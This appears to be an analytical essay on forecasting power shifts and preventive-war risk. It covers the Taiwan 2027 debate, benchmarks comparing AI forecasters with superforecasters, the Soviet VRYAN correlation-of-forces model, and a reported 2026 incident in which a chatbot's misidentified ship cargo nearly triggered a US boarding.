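In 2021 Russia spent roughly ten times as much on its armed forces as Ukraine did, but failed to take Kyiv the following year. *Deficiency of Disparity*, an article from the US Marine Corps University, argues that comparisons of CINC or GDP assume a country will mobilise everything it has, and leave out its readiness and its ability to project power over a distance. According to the article, studying the actual military operations explains the course of the Russo-Japanese War and the wars in Afghanistan and Ukraine better than these comparisons do.

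A war over Taiwan would involve most of the missing factors. The island is about 130 kilometres from the Chinese mainland at the nearest point, while American reinforcements would have to cross the Pacific. The Chinese navy has more than 370 ships and submarines and the American navy just under 300, but the American ships are larger on average and many of them are in other oceans. Japan's decision to fight or stay out could matter more than several years of Chinese growth. No index includes skill and morale. Since 2023 Xi Jinping has removed many senior officers, including He Weidong, the second-ranking general, in October 2025. The purges may have made the army more obedient or less competent, but they did not change China's CINC score.

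The rival's response is even harder to include in a projection, because it depends partly on the projection itself. In January 2024, Taiwan extended conscription from four months to a year in response to projections of Chinese strength. If such measures work, the projections that prompted them will look wrong.

Kitchen suggests simulation, including war games with human players, to see what each side would do with its resources. He warns that dashboards give false confidence even when they carry disclaimers, and that officials may start working to improve an indicator instead of what it measures. Robert McNamara's Pentagon, for example, used enemy body counts to measure progress in Vietnam.

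### The "Davidson window"

The best-known strategic date in current American debate, 2027, came from Senate testimony rather than a parity calculation. On 9 March 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, who then led American forces in the Indo-Pacific, told a Senate committee that Taiwan was one of China's ambitions and that the threat was "manifest during this decade, in fact, in the next six years". Commentators began to call those six years the Davidson window.

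In October 2020 the Chinese Communist Party set a military modernisation goal for 2027, the centenary of the People's Liberation Army. In June 2021 General Mark Milley, the highest-ranking American officer, told Congress that Xi Jinping had asked the army to bring forward its ability to seize Taiwan from 2035 to 2027. He stressed that this was a capability and not a decision to attack. William Burns, then head of the CIA, said in February 2023 that Xi had ordered the army to be ready by 2027, but that this did not mean he had decided to invade in that year or any other.

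A deadline for readiness is short, checkable and easy to put in a headline, and people who repeated the date soon often treated it as a forecast of war. In January 2023 General Mike Minihan, who ran the US Air Force's transport fleet, wrote in a memo to his officers that his gut told him they would fight China in 2025. That year passed without a war. In September 2024 the US Navy set a target of being ready for a war with China by 2027, so a date from an estimate of Chinese plans became part of American plans. Chinese officers could in turn read the target as a sign of what the United States expected.

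The evidence that China aims to be ready for a war over Taiwan by 2027 is much stronger than the evidence that it plans to attack that year. The Pentagon stated in its annual report of December 2025 that China expects to be able to fight and win such a war by the end of 2027. In March 2026 the American intelligence agencies assessed that China's leaders had no current plan to invade in 2027 and no fixed timetable for unification, which is compatible with the Pentagon's judgement. The Pentagon also expected China's nuclear stockpile to grow from a little over 600 warheads in 2024 to more than 1,000 by 2030, which suggests that China's military strength will not peak in 2027.

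Readiness in 2027 would give China a reason to attack that year only if its leaders expected their chances to get worse afterwards. Hal Brands and Michael Beckley argued in *Danger Zone* (2022) that they might expect this, because China's growth is slowing, its population is shrinking and its neighbours are arming. A Chinese leadership that believes China's official growth statistics would expect the country to be stronger in 2035 and could wait.

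## What AI adds to forecasts of power, and how accurate it is

Most AI forecasting systems predict how many people will die in a conflict next month, whether a government will fall this year or which side will win a simulated battle, rather than which of two states will be stronger in ten years. A net assessment staff can feed such forecasts into a longer projection, alongside the indices of power. The best systems now roughly match expert human forecasters on questions whose answers will be known within weeks or months, but nobody can yet measure their accuracy over ten years.

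### Systems in use and on trial

The best documented system is the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), a statistical model from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University. It uses records of past violence and data on economies, climate, geography and political institutions to forecast the expected number of battle deaths for each month up to three years ahead. PRIO (2025) reported that the model projected 28,300 deaths in Ukraine and 4,300 in Sudan for 2026. The code and forecasts are public. The British, German and Canadian governments use the forecasts for internal planning, according to PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), but users rarely tell the researchers how, so outsiders cannot tell whether a forecast has changed a decision.

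*Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, by Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman, describes RAND's method of the same name for political events, which combines scenario planning with forecasts from a crowd of people. Analysts write several scenarios and identify the forces that would drive each one and the signals that would show it happening. They turn the signals into narrow questions with clear answers. Forecasters estimate the probability of each answer, and the analysts feed these estimates back into the scenarios. RAND has since closed the crowd-forecasting programme behind the method.

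An AI system of the same name, which RAND completed in February 2026, is less well documented. For The Economist's *Cloudy, with a chance of revolt* (2026), it put the chance of regime collapse or replacement in Iran by the end of the year at 20 per cent, higher than many experts would have said. It used no classified intelligence, and nobody vetted its inputs or output, which analysts would normally do for a government client. Anthony Vassalo, RAND's head of prediction technology, called it "the better crystal ball" that policymakers had long sought, but the article reported no track record to support that claim.

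Language models can attempt almost any forecasting question. The strongest entries on ForecastBench add further steps around the models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes one from the company Cassi AI. The system splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, discards what is old or irrelevant and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then analyses their reasoning and produces the final probability.

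Most public information about military planning tools comes from announcements. In March 2025 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced Thunderforge, a system that Scale AI would build for the American commands in the Indo-Pacific and Europe. It is meant to help staff draft plans and test them in simulations, but the announcement contained no results. In an American air force experiment the same year, software drafted plans much faster than officers did, though Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force said afterwards that not all of the software's plans were workable.

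The Chinese evidence is similar. Reuters reported in October 2025 that researchers at Xi'an Technological University had built a planning system on the Chinese language model DeepSeek. They said it could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners. That claim concerns only speed. *AI For Strategic Warning* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank SCSP, described a single simulation covering every source of risk as still a distant goal. It recommended that American and British agencies first sort out their data, which it considered a bigger obstacle than the quality of the AI.

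### How language models compare with expert forecasters

Researchers usually grade probability forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability *f* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

(*f* − *o*)²

Suppose an Iran specialist had put the chance of the regime falling within the year at 5 per cent, where RAND's system put it at 20. If the regime survives, the system scores 0.2² = 0.04 and the specialist does better with 0.05² = 0.0025, since lower scores are better. If the regime falls, the system scores 0.8² = 0.64 and the specialist 0.95² ≈ 0.90. One outcome is not enough to show which was better calibrated, so researchers average the score over many questions. A forecaster who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

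The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have proved unusually accurate in forecasting tournaments. Some of its questions are about published data series, such as share prices and counts of violent events, and others come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. The benchmark converts a Brier score *B* into an index, 100 × (1 − √*B*), on which always guessing 50 per cent scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100.

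Harford (2026) reports in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that in autumn 2026 superforecasters scored 68.9 on this index and the best specialised AI systems scored 68.8. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and language models without special tuning scored a little over 61. A score of 68.9 is much better than guessing but far from certainty. A forecaster would get it by giving a 68.9 per cent chance to each of a series of events that all then happened.

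AI forecasting has improved quickly. A year earlier, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model had an average Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters. By July 2026, the institute could no longer statistically distinguish Cassi's system, or entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, from superforecasters.

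The comparison is weaker than the index suggests, because the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems answer different ones today. The institute adjusts for difficulty but concedes that this becomes less reliable with time. *The copier line*, a critical analysis of the benchmark, notes that the superforecasters' 57 resolved market questions together count as much as their 521 data questions. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports superforecasters' objections that many questions concern weather, sport or finance, where access to data helps more than judgement, and that with enough entries some system will eventually beat the human mark by luck. Both points are reasonable, though Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions.

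Better evidence comes from the forecasting website Metaculus, which compares the scores of bots and professional forecasters. In summer 2026, a team of the ten best bots finished 0.26 points per question behind ten professionals, a gap that chance could easily explain (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Rough parity between the bot team and the professionals on questions of this kind is therefore credible, although four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

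### How well the conflict models do

The VIEWS team ran an open challenge in which thirteen research institutions forecast deaths in armed conflicts involving a state, both for whole countries and for small areas of Africa and the Middle East. Each forecast had to be a probability distribution, because an average of ten deaths doesn't show whether there is a small chance of a thousand. PRIO reported that as of February 2025 a simple benchmark called Conflictology led both the country and local rankings. At the local level, it uses the death tolls from an earlier twelve-month period as the possible outcomes for each month of the forecast.

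A team from the University of the German Armed Forces in Munich later came first among the local-level entries. The same university is building a "prediction hub" for Germany's defence ministry. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2025) also tests the team's models on earlier years. The table compares the paper's main model with a forecast of no deaths anywhere. The score extends the Brier score from a yes-or-no event to a range of possible death tolls, and lower is again better.

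| Year | Munich model | Forecast of no deaths | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.130 | 0.144 | 10% |
| 2019 | 0.101 | 0.115 | 12% |
| 2020 | 0.118 | 0.132 | 11% |
| 2021 | 0.925 | 0.940 | 2% |
| 2022 | 1.127 | 1.138 | 1% |
| 2023 | 0.215 | 0.224 | 4% |

Forecasting no deaths works well because fewer than 0.4 per cent of the areas have a recorded death in an average month. Mittermaier and colleagues used simulated data to show that small differences in this score probably reflect large differences in forecast quality. Their models clearly beat the benchmarks in countries that had any violence, but their advantage almost vanished in 2021 and 2022, the years of heavy fighting in Ethiopia's Tigray region, when several times as many people died as in the other years.

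In the same way, the Brier score can make a cautious forecaster look better than they are. If an event happens once in a hundred cases, someone who always rules it out scores 0.01, where 0 is perfect. On most measures in *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025), VIEWS and a newer model easily beat the assumption that nothing would change, but that assumption remained competitive on the Brier score.

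Conflict models are also better at predicting where people will die than when. VIEWS correctly identified seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024, but past violence is the best predictor of future violence, so much of that success comes from recognising wars already under way. Corrado Scognamillo, who works on crisis risk at the UN Development Programme, told The Economist that all the models appear unreliable at predicting the start of a new conflict. A preventive war between two states at peace would be a new conflict, and a leader worried about a strategic window most needs to know the timing.

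### From next month to the next decade

Even a year may be too far ahead for some methods. *The geometry of conflict* (2026), which matches the recent pattern of violence to similar past patterns, forecasts only six months ahead because such patterns probably can't reliably predict violence twelve months ahead. Parts of the military balance change more slowly. Most people who will be of military age in 2036 are already alive, and a shipyard's order book shows much of what it will deliver in the next few years. But forecasting the overall balance still requires predicting wars, alliances, budgets and inventions.

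Feedback on such forecasts comes too late to improve them. A forecast about 2036 cannot be scored until 2036, when the model that produced it will be long out of use. ForecastBench does not solve this problem, because the questions resolved so far skew towards the shortest horizons, as Good Judgment points out in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which covers a somewhat longer period, superforecasters did no better overall than subject specialists on 38 questions answered in 2022 and resolved by mid-2025. So a model that equals superforecasters on next month's questions may have no advantage over a good China specialist on a question about 2029.

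There are few comparable historical cases, and only a handful of major power shifts have involved nuclear-armed states. Testing a model on ten new cases would take decades, and a model that overestimates the chance of a shift could still look well calibrated. If it gives each of ten separate shifts a 70 per cent chance when the true chance is 50 per cent, seven or more will still occur about one time in six.

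Rivals also conceal their strength, and they change their plans when they learn what others expect. A language model searching the open web finds what a government chooses to publish, along with disinformation, which according to The Economist is making social media less useful to forecasters. If the neighbour in the invented case cancels a missile programme because it fears an attack, years of data on that programme become misleading.

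New technology is one of the likelier causes of a fast shift in power, and it is especially hard to forecast. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters saw only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematical problems, that year, but AI solved one in September. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, though some experts doubt that this shows a flaw in the forecasters' methods.

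### False alarms about rare events

Suppose a staff builds a system to warn that a rival will make a breakthrough that transforms the military balance, and that this happens in one year out of a hundred. The system has 95 per cent sensitivity, so it raises an alarm in 95 per cent of the years with a breakthrough. It also has 95 per cent specificity, so it stays silent in 95 per cent of the years without one. Over 10,000 such years it would produce these results:

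| | Breakthrough | No breakthrough | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| No alarm | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Of the 590 alarms, 495 (84 per cent) are false. An alarm still raises the probability of a breakthrough from 1 to 16 per cent, which is a good reason to send more reconnaissance flights but not to start a war. For half the alarms to be right, the system would need a specificity of about 99 per cent. Overall accuracy does not reveal this problem. The system is right in 95 per cent of years, but an official who never raised an alarm would be right in 99 per cent of years and still miss every breakthrough.

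The staff could check the alarm against a second system with the same accuracy. If the two systems' errors are independent, an alarm from both raises the probability from 16 to 78 per cent. But if both run on the same language model and read the same sources, the second may repeat the first one's mistake, which would leave the probability close to 16 per cent.

### When many analysts use the same models

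Separate staffs may unknowingly rely on the same model, because a few companies make the strongest language models and other firms build products on them. Torchcast, for example, which had three of the leading entries in ForecastBench's preliminary rankings in July 2026, combines models it trained with commercially available ones.

If *n* forecasts each have a typical error of *s*, and the correlation between any two errors is *r*, the typical error of their average is

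*s* × √(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

If ten forecasts each have a typical error of 10 percentage points and their errors are independent, their average is off by about 3 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average is off by about 9, and adding ninety more forecasts barely helps. The 0.8 is an assumption, and the real figure will vary with the question and the models. A president who sees ten agencies agree would naturally feel more confident, but with errors this correlated, their agreement would be little more informative than a single report. On Metaculus, a team of all 274 bots still finished 12 points behind the professionals, though this may be mostly because the weaker bots lowered its score.

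Different models can make the same error if they use the same inputs. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures prices swung sharply towards implying that the Federal Reserve would stop raising interest rates. Superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts, and they were right. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that an AI system anchored to market prices cannot avoid following such a swing. An intelligence staff could have the same problem if all its systems drew on one mistaken estimate of a rival's missile production.

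If two rival governments consult similar models, they may both accept the same mistaken forecast of a power shift, and agreeing on the forecast would not solve the commitment problem.

### More scenarios and faster updates

Supporters of AI forecasting reply that human staffs share many of these weaknesses and have fewer ways to compensate. De Neufville (2026) writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a language model can do research in half an hour that would take an experienced forecaster a week. It can therefore base more of a forecast on historical frequencies and less on impressions. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but language models are in fact faster at this research.

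Speed also lets a staff examine many more futures. Ten yes-or-no uncertainties combine into 1,024 possible outcomes. Alexander notes that this would be a crazy number to ask people to forecast, but a machine can do it for extra expense. The president in the invented case could ask what happens to the balance if her neighbour's economy slows, if its aircraft arrive late, or if her own government buys air defences. If her country keeps its advantage in most of these futures, its decline is not inevitable and she has less reason to attack. A staff that produces one central projection a year could easily miss this.

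This use depends on conditional forecasts, which estimate what will happen if something else does, and AI systems have not yet been shown to make these well. About a year before Alexander wrote in November 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts told him that the systems were probably still behind top superforecasters. The institute is now testing the systems with Freeciv, a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows, which they cannot do with a real arms race. All 1,024 futures would also rest on the same model's assumptions, so they would not be independent evidence.

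Faster updating lets a staff withdraw a mistaken warning within days, where an annual assessment might leave it in place for a year. But more frequent estimates also create more chances for a false warning. In the earlier example of an uncertain decline, the government attacked if it put the probability of the decline above 64 per cent. Suppose the correct figure is 55 per cent, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 points. A single annual estimate has a 3.6 per cent chance of exceeding 64. With monthly estimates, the chance that at least one of the twelve exceeds 64 is about 36 per cent. A government that attacks because of that estimate cannot undo the war when the next one is lower. Averaging the estimates over the year would almost eliminate this risk, but only if their errors were independent.

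## The Soviet VRYAN model and its danger threshold

In the late 1970s the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, began running a computer model called VRYAN, a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack". The model compared Soviet and American strength, and the KGB wanted it to warn when the Soviet Union had become so weak relative to the United States that an American nuclear first strike was likely. VRYAN is the closest historical precedent for a government monitoring a computer model's estimate as it approaches a danger threshold.

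*The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, gives the fullest account of the model. The independent board read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials. The report was secret until 2015, and the released version still redacts most of the sources on the model, so outsiders cannot assess the informants behind the scores below.

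### Forty thousand elements and one score

Soviet officials used the term "correlation of forces" for the overall balance of military, economic and political strength between two sides. The KGB told the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that it could no longer assess that balance properly without a computer. Military and economic specialists then built a database of about 40,000 weighted elements. The Board did not know the individual elements, but the designers reportedly drew them from the factors they thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce, natural resources and currency reserves. The Politburo reportedly received monthly results.

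The designers fixed American power at 100 and expressed Soviet power as a percentage of it.

| Soviet score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe from an American first strike |
| 45 | The score calculated by 1984 |
| 40 | The critical threshold, below which the Soviet Union would be dangerously inferior |

Some KGB officers had expected technological progress to raise the score, but it fell. If it dropped below 40, the KGB and the military leadership would tell the Politburo that they could no longer guarantee the country's security.

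An early result may have helped start a much larger intelligence effort. Fischer (1997) reports in *A Cold War Conundrum* that a KGB computer estimate in early 1981 showed the correlation of forces turning against the Soviet Union, though his source is a newspaper article. He calls the estimate a long-range forecast and says the Politburo responded with "a full-scale hurricane alert". In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a closed conference of his officers that the United States was preparing for war. The KGB and military intelligence began a worldwide search for signs of an attack. The Board calls both the computer model and this search VRYAN, but most historians call the search RYAN.

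A falling score was evidence of gradual decline, the usual motive for preventive war, but the KGB treated it as a warning of attack, which is a motive for preemption. A Soviet leader who accepted that reasoning could see several years of slow economic growth as a reason to strike within weeks, even if no American unit had moved.

### How the design could create a window

The analysts inferred a risk of attack from Soviet decline because they had assumed in advance that the United States might launch a surprise attack if it ever gained decisive overall superiority. The model could estimate how superior the United States was, but none of its 40,000 elements could show whether superiority would lead to an attack. There was evidence against this assumption. The United States had not attacked while it alone had the atomic bomb, and it did not attack in 1984, when the Soviet score was 15 points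 below the supposedly safe level.

Weights taken from the Second World War made the score less relevant to a nuclear war. Steel, oil and manpower help win a war that lasts for years, but deterring a nuclear attack depends on how many weapons would survive it and whether anyone could still order their use. American simulations that approximated VRYAN suggested that, after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads that their war plans required, or about 1,500. The Board treated this as a serious vulnerability, and for fighting a war it was, but 1,500 warheads would have been enough to devastate every large American city.

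Soviet leaders had better reason to worry about their own survival. Probably no more than three of them could authorise a nuclear launch. The leadership calculated that the Pershing II, which NATO began to deploy in West Germany in late 1983, would give Moscow about eight minutes' warning. According to American figures, the missile could not reach Moscow from there, but Warsaw Pact sources credited it with a longer range. A danger of this kind would barely change an index of national power, and Soviet leaders could reduce the danger by changing who could order a launch.

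Combining everything into a single score also hid the reasons for a change. Suppose the model had weighted economic and military strength equally, and the Soviet Union scored 30 on the first and 60 on the second. Its overall score would be 45. If the economic score then fell to 20, the overall score would reach the critical 40, even though Soviet forces were as strong as before. American growth could have the same effect, because the scale always set the United States at 100. If Soviet power stayed constant while American power grew by 3 per cent a year, a score of 45 would fall to 40 in about four years.

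The Board does not explain how the designers chose 40. A country at 39 is in almost the same position as one at 41, but under the KGB's rule only the lower score would have triggered a formal warning to the Politburo. A fixed threshold also encourages people to calculate when they will reach it. The Board gives no scores for earlier years, but if, for example, the score had fallen steadily from 60 to 45 over five years, the same trend would take it below 40 in less than two more years. If it had started at 50 instead, it would take another five years to reach 40. The deadline would depend heavily on an old estimate that nobody could check.

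### Collectors who had to look for an attack

Soviet intelligence officers working on RYAN had to answer a question that presupposed part of the answer. Andropov demanded a list of collection requirements by November 1981, and some officers thought the rush had led to poor requirements. In February 1983 Moscow ordered its stations in NATO countries to report every two weeks, even if they had found nothing new.

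The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) lists the signs its officers were to look for. Some entries were sensible, such as crews taking nuclear bombs out of storage and loading them onto aircraft that were not normally on alert. Others included an unusual number of cars parked at the White House, former presidents arriving in Washington, officials leaving receptions early, and a warning to the National Archives to protect its most important documents. Increased anti-Soviet propaganda was also on the list, so a harsh speech could count as evidence of preparations for war.

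The full catalogue had 292 indicators, according to files of the Stasi, the East German security service. Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, in *Forecasting Nuclear War*, report that in 1986 the East Germans considered 226 of them covered to some degree. If each of those 226 had a 5 per cent chance of appearing in a month without any preparation for war, about eleven would appear in such a month on average. An indicator is useful only if it is more common before an attack than at other times, and nobody had a record of past nuclear attacks to show which indicators were. The files do not appear to rank the indicators or weight them numerically, and they do not specify how many would have been enough to predict an attack.

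Much of what is known about the reporting comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for British intelligence. None of the London station's political officers who worked on RYAN believed an attack was imminent, but they sent Moscow the alarming details it had requested. Moscow wanted to know about blood drives, so London reported a local campaign for blood donors, and headquarters praised the report as especially interesting. In March 1984 the station took a story about a cruise missile exercise from a British newspaper and sent it as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". The station usually did not tell Moscow where its information came from.

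The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board described a self-reinforcing cycle in which worried leaders demanded more reports and the reports increased their worry. Harmless items from public sources also entered the database. Twenty such reports might look like independent confirmation, even though officers had written them all in response to one instruction from Moscow. The officers in London mostly did not report their private doubts, which would have been more useful to Moscow than news of the blood drive.

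Senior officials recognized that the indicators could mislead them. In August 1984 the KGB's Lev Shapkin discussed this risk with Markus Wolf, the head of East German foreign intelligence. Wolf wrote afterwards that analysts had to keep checking whether events amounted to a crisis. The system could also produce reassuring reports. A KGB summary for May 1988 described American and NATO activity as essentially ordinary. By then the superpowers had signed a treaty to destroy their medium-range missiles, but the monthly search for signs of a surprise attack continued.

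### How much influence the model had

One source told the Board that the Soviet Union would launch a preemptive attack within a few weeks of its score falling below 40. If that was Soviet policy, a drop of five more points could have started a nuclear war. But the Board found no apparent link between the model and military operational plans, and no evidence that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on its results. It could not tell how much the model was influencing the Politburo's thinking. Although alarming, a KGB warning that it could no longer guarantee the country's security would not have been an order to attack.

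The Board suspected that the model carried weight because almost all the top leaders had trained as engineers and might trust a result that looked scientific. This is plausible, since people often check a machine's output less than they should, but the Board gives no example of a Soviet leader citing the score to justify a decision.

The historian Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), doubts the system had much influence. Using archives from former Warsaw Pact states, he argues that RYAN was still a research project in 1983. The KGB housed it in a research institute and did not settle the final list of 292 indicators until 1986. In the autumn of 1983 Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of the KGB's foreign intelligence, told the East Germans that the central decisions about it had not yet been made. Vadim Zagladin, a senior party official, pointed out that American warning computers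 had mistaken geese and forest fires for Soviet attacks, and thought Soviet leaders should be equally sceptical of a Soviet system.

This is strong evidence that no mature RYAN system was guiding Soviet decisions in 1983, but it does not rule out an older, simpler program that only calculated the balance of power. Schaefer and colleagues note that Gordievsky reported a large computer model of the correlation of forces, which he placed in the Ministry of Defence, not the KGB. The Board's informants may have described two projects as one. The 40,000 elements and the score of 45 are therefore less certain than the existence of the worldwide search for signs of an attack.

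### Was the war scare real?

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. That year the staff tested new communication procedures and simulated the move from normal readiness to full alert. Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert, and helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. Soviet aircraft flew more than 36 intelligence missions, significantly more than during earlier Able Archer exercises. Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence officer, advised against raising the readiness of American forces in Europe in response. The Board thought his advice fortunate but ill-informed, because nobody had told him that Soviet leaders might fear an attack.

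American intelligence agencies played down the episode. In estimates from May and August 1984, they stated that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict", and they dismissed the talk of war as propaganda. In a 1987 estimate, they accepted that some Soviet leaders might have become more worried, but judged that the leadership as a whole had not considered a surprise peacetime attack a serious prospect. A 1988 estimate treated the reports about VRYAN as reliable, but very few officials were allowed to read it.

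The Board concluded that the fear had been genuine, partly because the Soviet government had made real sacrifices. It kept army trucks and soldiers back from the harvest for the first time since 1968, converted a tractor plant to make tanks and cut production of civilian aircraft. William Casey, the director of the CIA, had made this argument to President Reagan in June 1984. He wrote that bluster is easy, but these measures left some resources vulnerable, or improved readiness but caused discontent among consumers and troops. In a diary entry that month, published by the National Security Archive (2013), Reagan wondered whether the Soviets "are scared of us & think we are a threat".

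Miles replies that Soviet leaders never thought Able Archer was cover for an attack and never considered striking first. He points out that the claim of a near-war rests mainly on several versions of Gordievsky's recollections, and that the memoirs of leading Soviet officials do not mention the exercise. In 1981 Andropov told the East German security minister that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one. Andropov thought the United States wanted enough superiority to declare "checkmate" without fighting.

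Miles is more convincing about the leaders' intentions than about the alert. American intelligence detected the raised readiness of Soviet aircraft without Gordievsky's help, so something about the exercise, or about that autumn, had worried Soviet commanders. But the Board acknowledged that the United States saw no large-scale mobilisation, and it found the depth of Soviet concern hard to judge. The costly measures are consistent with preparing to survive a later attack as well as with expecting one that month. There is good evidence that Soviet leaders feared falling behind, but little evidence that they came close to launching a first strike.

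That fear of falling behind was less reassuring than some American analysts thought, because worry about a distant decline is what drives preventive war. In late 1983 they had reasoned that Moscow was worried about the balance of power five to ten years ahead and not about an attack in the near future. Andropov and his colleagues held back because they knew that a nuclear war would be a catastrophe for their own country, however low the score fell.

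The first joint net assessment of the Soviet Union by the Pentagon and the CIA, dated 14 November 1983, had a related weakness, because it compared the two arsenals without finding out how the Soviets compared them. The Pentagon and the CIA acknowledged that they had assumed Soviet assessments were similar to American ones, and that they did not know what would convince Soviet leaders that an American strike was imminent.

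### Several explanations, each with a probability and a cost

The main criticism of the 1984 estimates by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board was that the analysts had settled on one strong conclusion and explained away the facts that did not fit. For questions on which the country's survival might depend, the Board recommended that they set out each major explanation in full and weigh both the probability that it is correct and the harm that would follow from wrongly rejecting it.

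The Board offered three explanations of Soviet behaviour and conceded that an analyst in 1984 could reasonably have thought the third less likely than the other two. The table adds invented figures to show how the method works.

| Explanation | Probability | Harm if wrongly rejected | Probability × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda to slow Western rearmament | 50% | 1 | 0.5 |
| A power struggle in the Kremlin | 30% | 2 | 0.6 |
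| Genuine fear of an American first strike | 20% | 100 | 20 |

Officials who see only the most likely explanation will carry on as before. The whole table gives them a reason to make exercises less provocative, even if they believe the Soviet talk of war is probably propaganda, because the precaution does little harm if they are right.

If the possible response is an attack, the decision-maker must also estimate the harm from acting on a wrong explanation. Suppose a Soviet analyst had put the chance of an American first strike at 2 per cent and the harm from ignoring a real one at 100. The product is 2, enough to justify moving some bombers to safer airfields. But a Soviet first strike would itself have started a nuclear war, and in 98 cases out of 100 there would have been no American attack to forestall. A method meant to prevent complacency could make a reckless attack look prudent if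 it left out the harm from acting wrongly.

In this form, a 1984 report to the Politburo would have given several possible explanations for the score of 45. The United States might be gaining the strength to attack. It might, as Andropov had suggested, want superiority in order to win concessions without a war. Or the model's wartime weights might misrepresent the nuclear balance. Each explanation would have called for a different response. The report could also have listed future events that would make one of them more likely, as an earlier CIA review panel had advised for American estimates. The Board thought such reports would appear only if policymakers insisted on them, and did not expect any simple reorganisation to produce them.

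## How a machine's estimate reaches a decision

The KGB's officers in London left their private doubts out of the cables they sent to Moscow. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an American intelligence report went out with no sign of how doubtful its main claim was. The claim, that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, was false and had come from a chatbot.

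*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) first reported the episode for CNN on 18 September, citing four people familiar with it. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) retells it step by step. An analyst in US Special Operations Command queried a chatbot using intelligence about a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The system combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI to help rewrite the answer as a standard intelligence report and circulated it. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and military aircraft were already airborne, when officials looked more closely at the report. They discovered that AI had helped to produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and the operation stopped.

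The rewriting may have done as much harm as the original mistake. Officers know that a chatbot's answer could be wrong, but when they read a formatted intelligence report, they expect that a trained analyst has weighed the sources.

The public evidence comes from one news organisation's anonymous sources. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) reports that CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, and that it was unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. One source said the report "almost started a war", but China might have responded to a boarding with only a diplomatic protest.

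The mistake concerned one ship, and someone could check the claim about its cargo before the boarding party set off. A leader considering preventive war can't check a forecast of the balance of power in 2031 that way, but usually has months to examine its inputs and reasoning, much longer than the officers had.

In *Computer Says, “War”*, Erskine and Miller distinguish two ways AI could enter a decision to go to war: automated self-defence, in which a machine responds to an attack, and decision support, in which it informs the people who decide. A preventive war would almost certainly involve decision support, so much depends on what those people do with the machine's output.

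### From the model to the analyst

A language model may give a different answer when a question is repeated or reworded. Suppose an analyst in the invented case asks a model once for the chance that the neighbour will have the stronger army by 2031, and gets 58 per cent. If she had asked twenty times, she might have seen answers from 35 to 80 per cent and put much less weight on any of them. Even a narrow range would show only that the model is consistent, since it could make the same mistake every time.

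A decision-maker's knowledge of AI may affect whether she checks its answer. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, 2024) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to identify aircraft with advice from either an AI system or a human analyst. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little about AI and levelled off among those who knew the most.

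These participants were members of the public, so professional analysts may behave differently. In 2023, Paul Lushenko, an American army officer, surveyed students at the US Army and Naval War Colleges and found that officers could distrust AI-enabled military technology and still support its adoption. Distrust expressed in a survey is therefore weak evidence that an officer will check a particular report.

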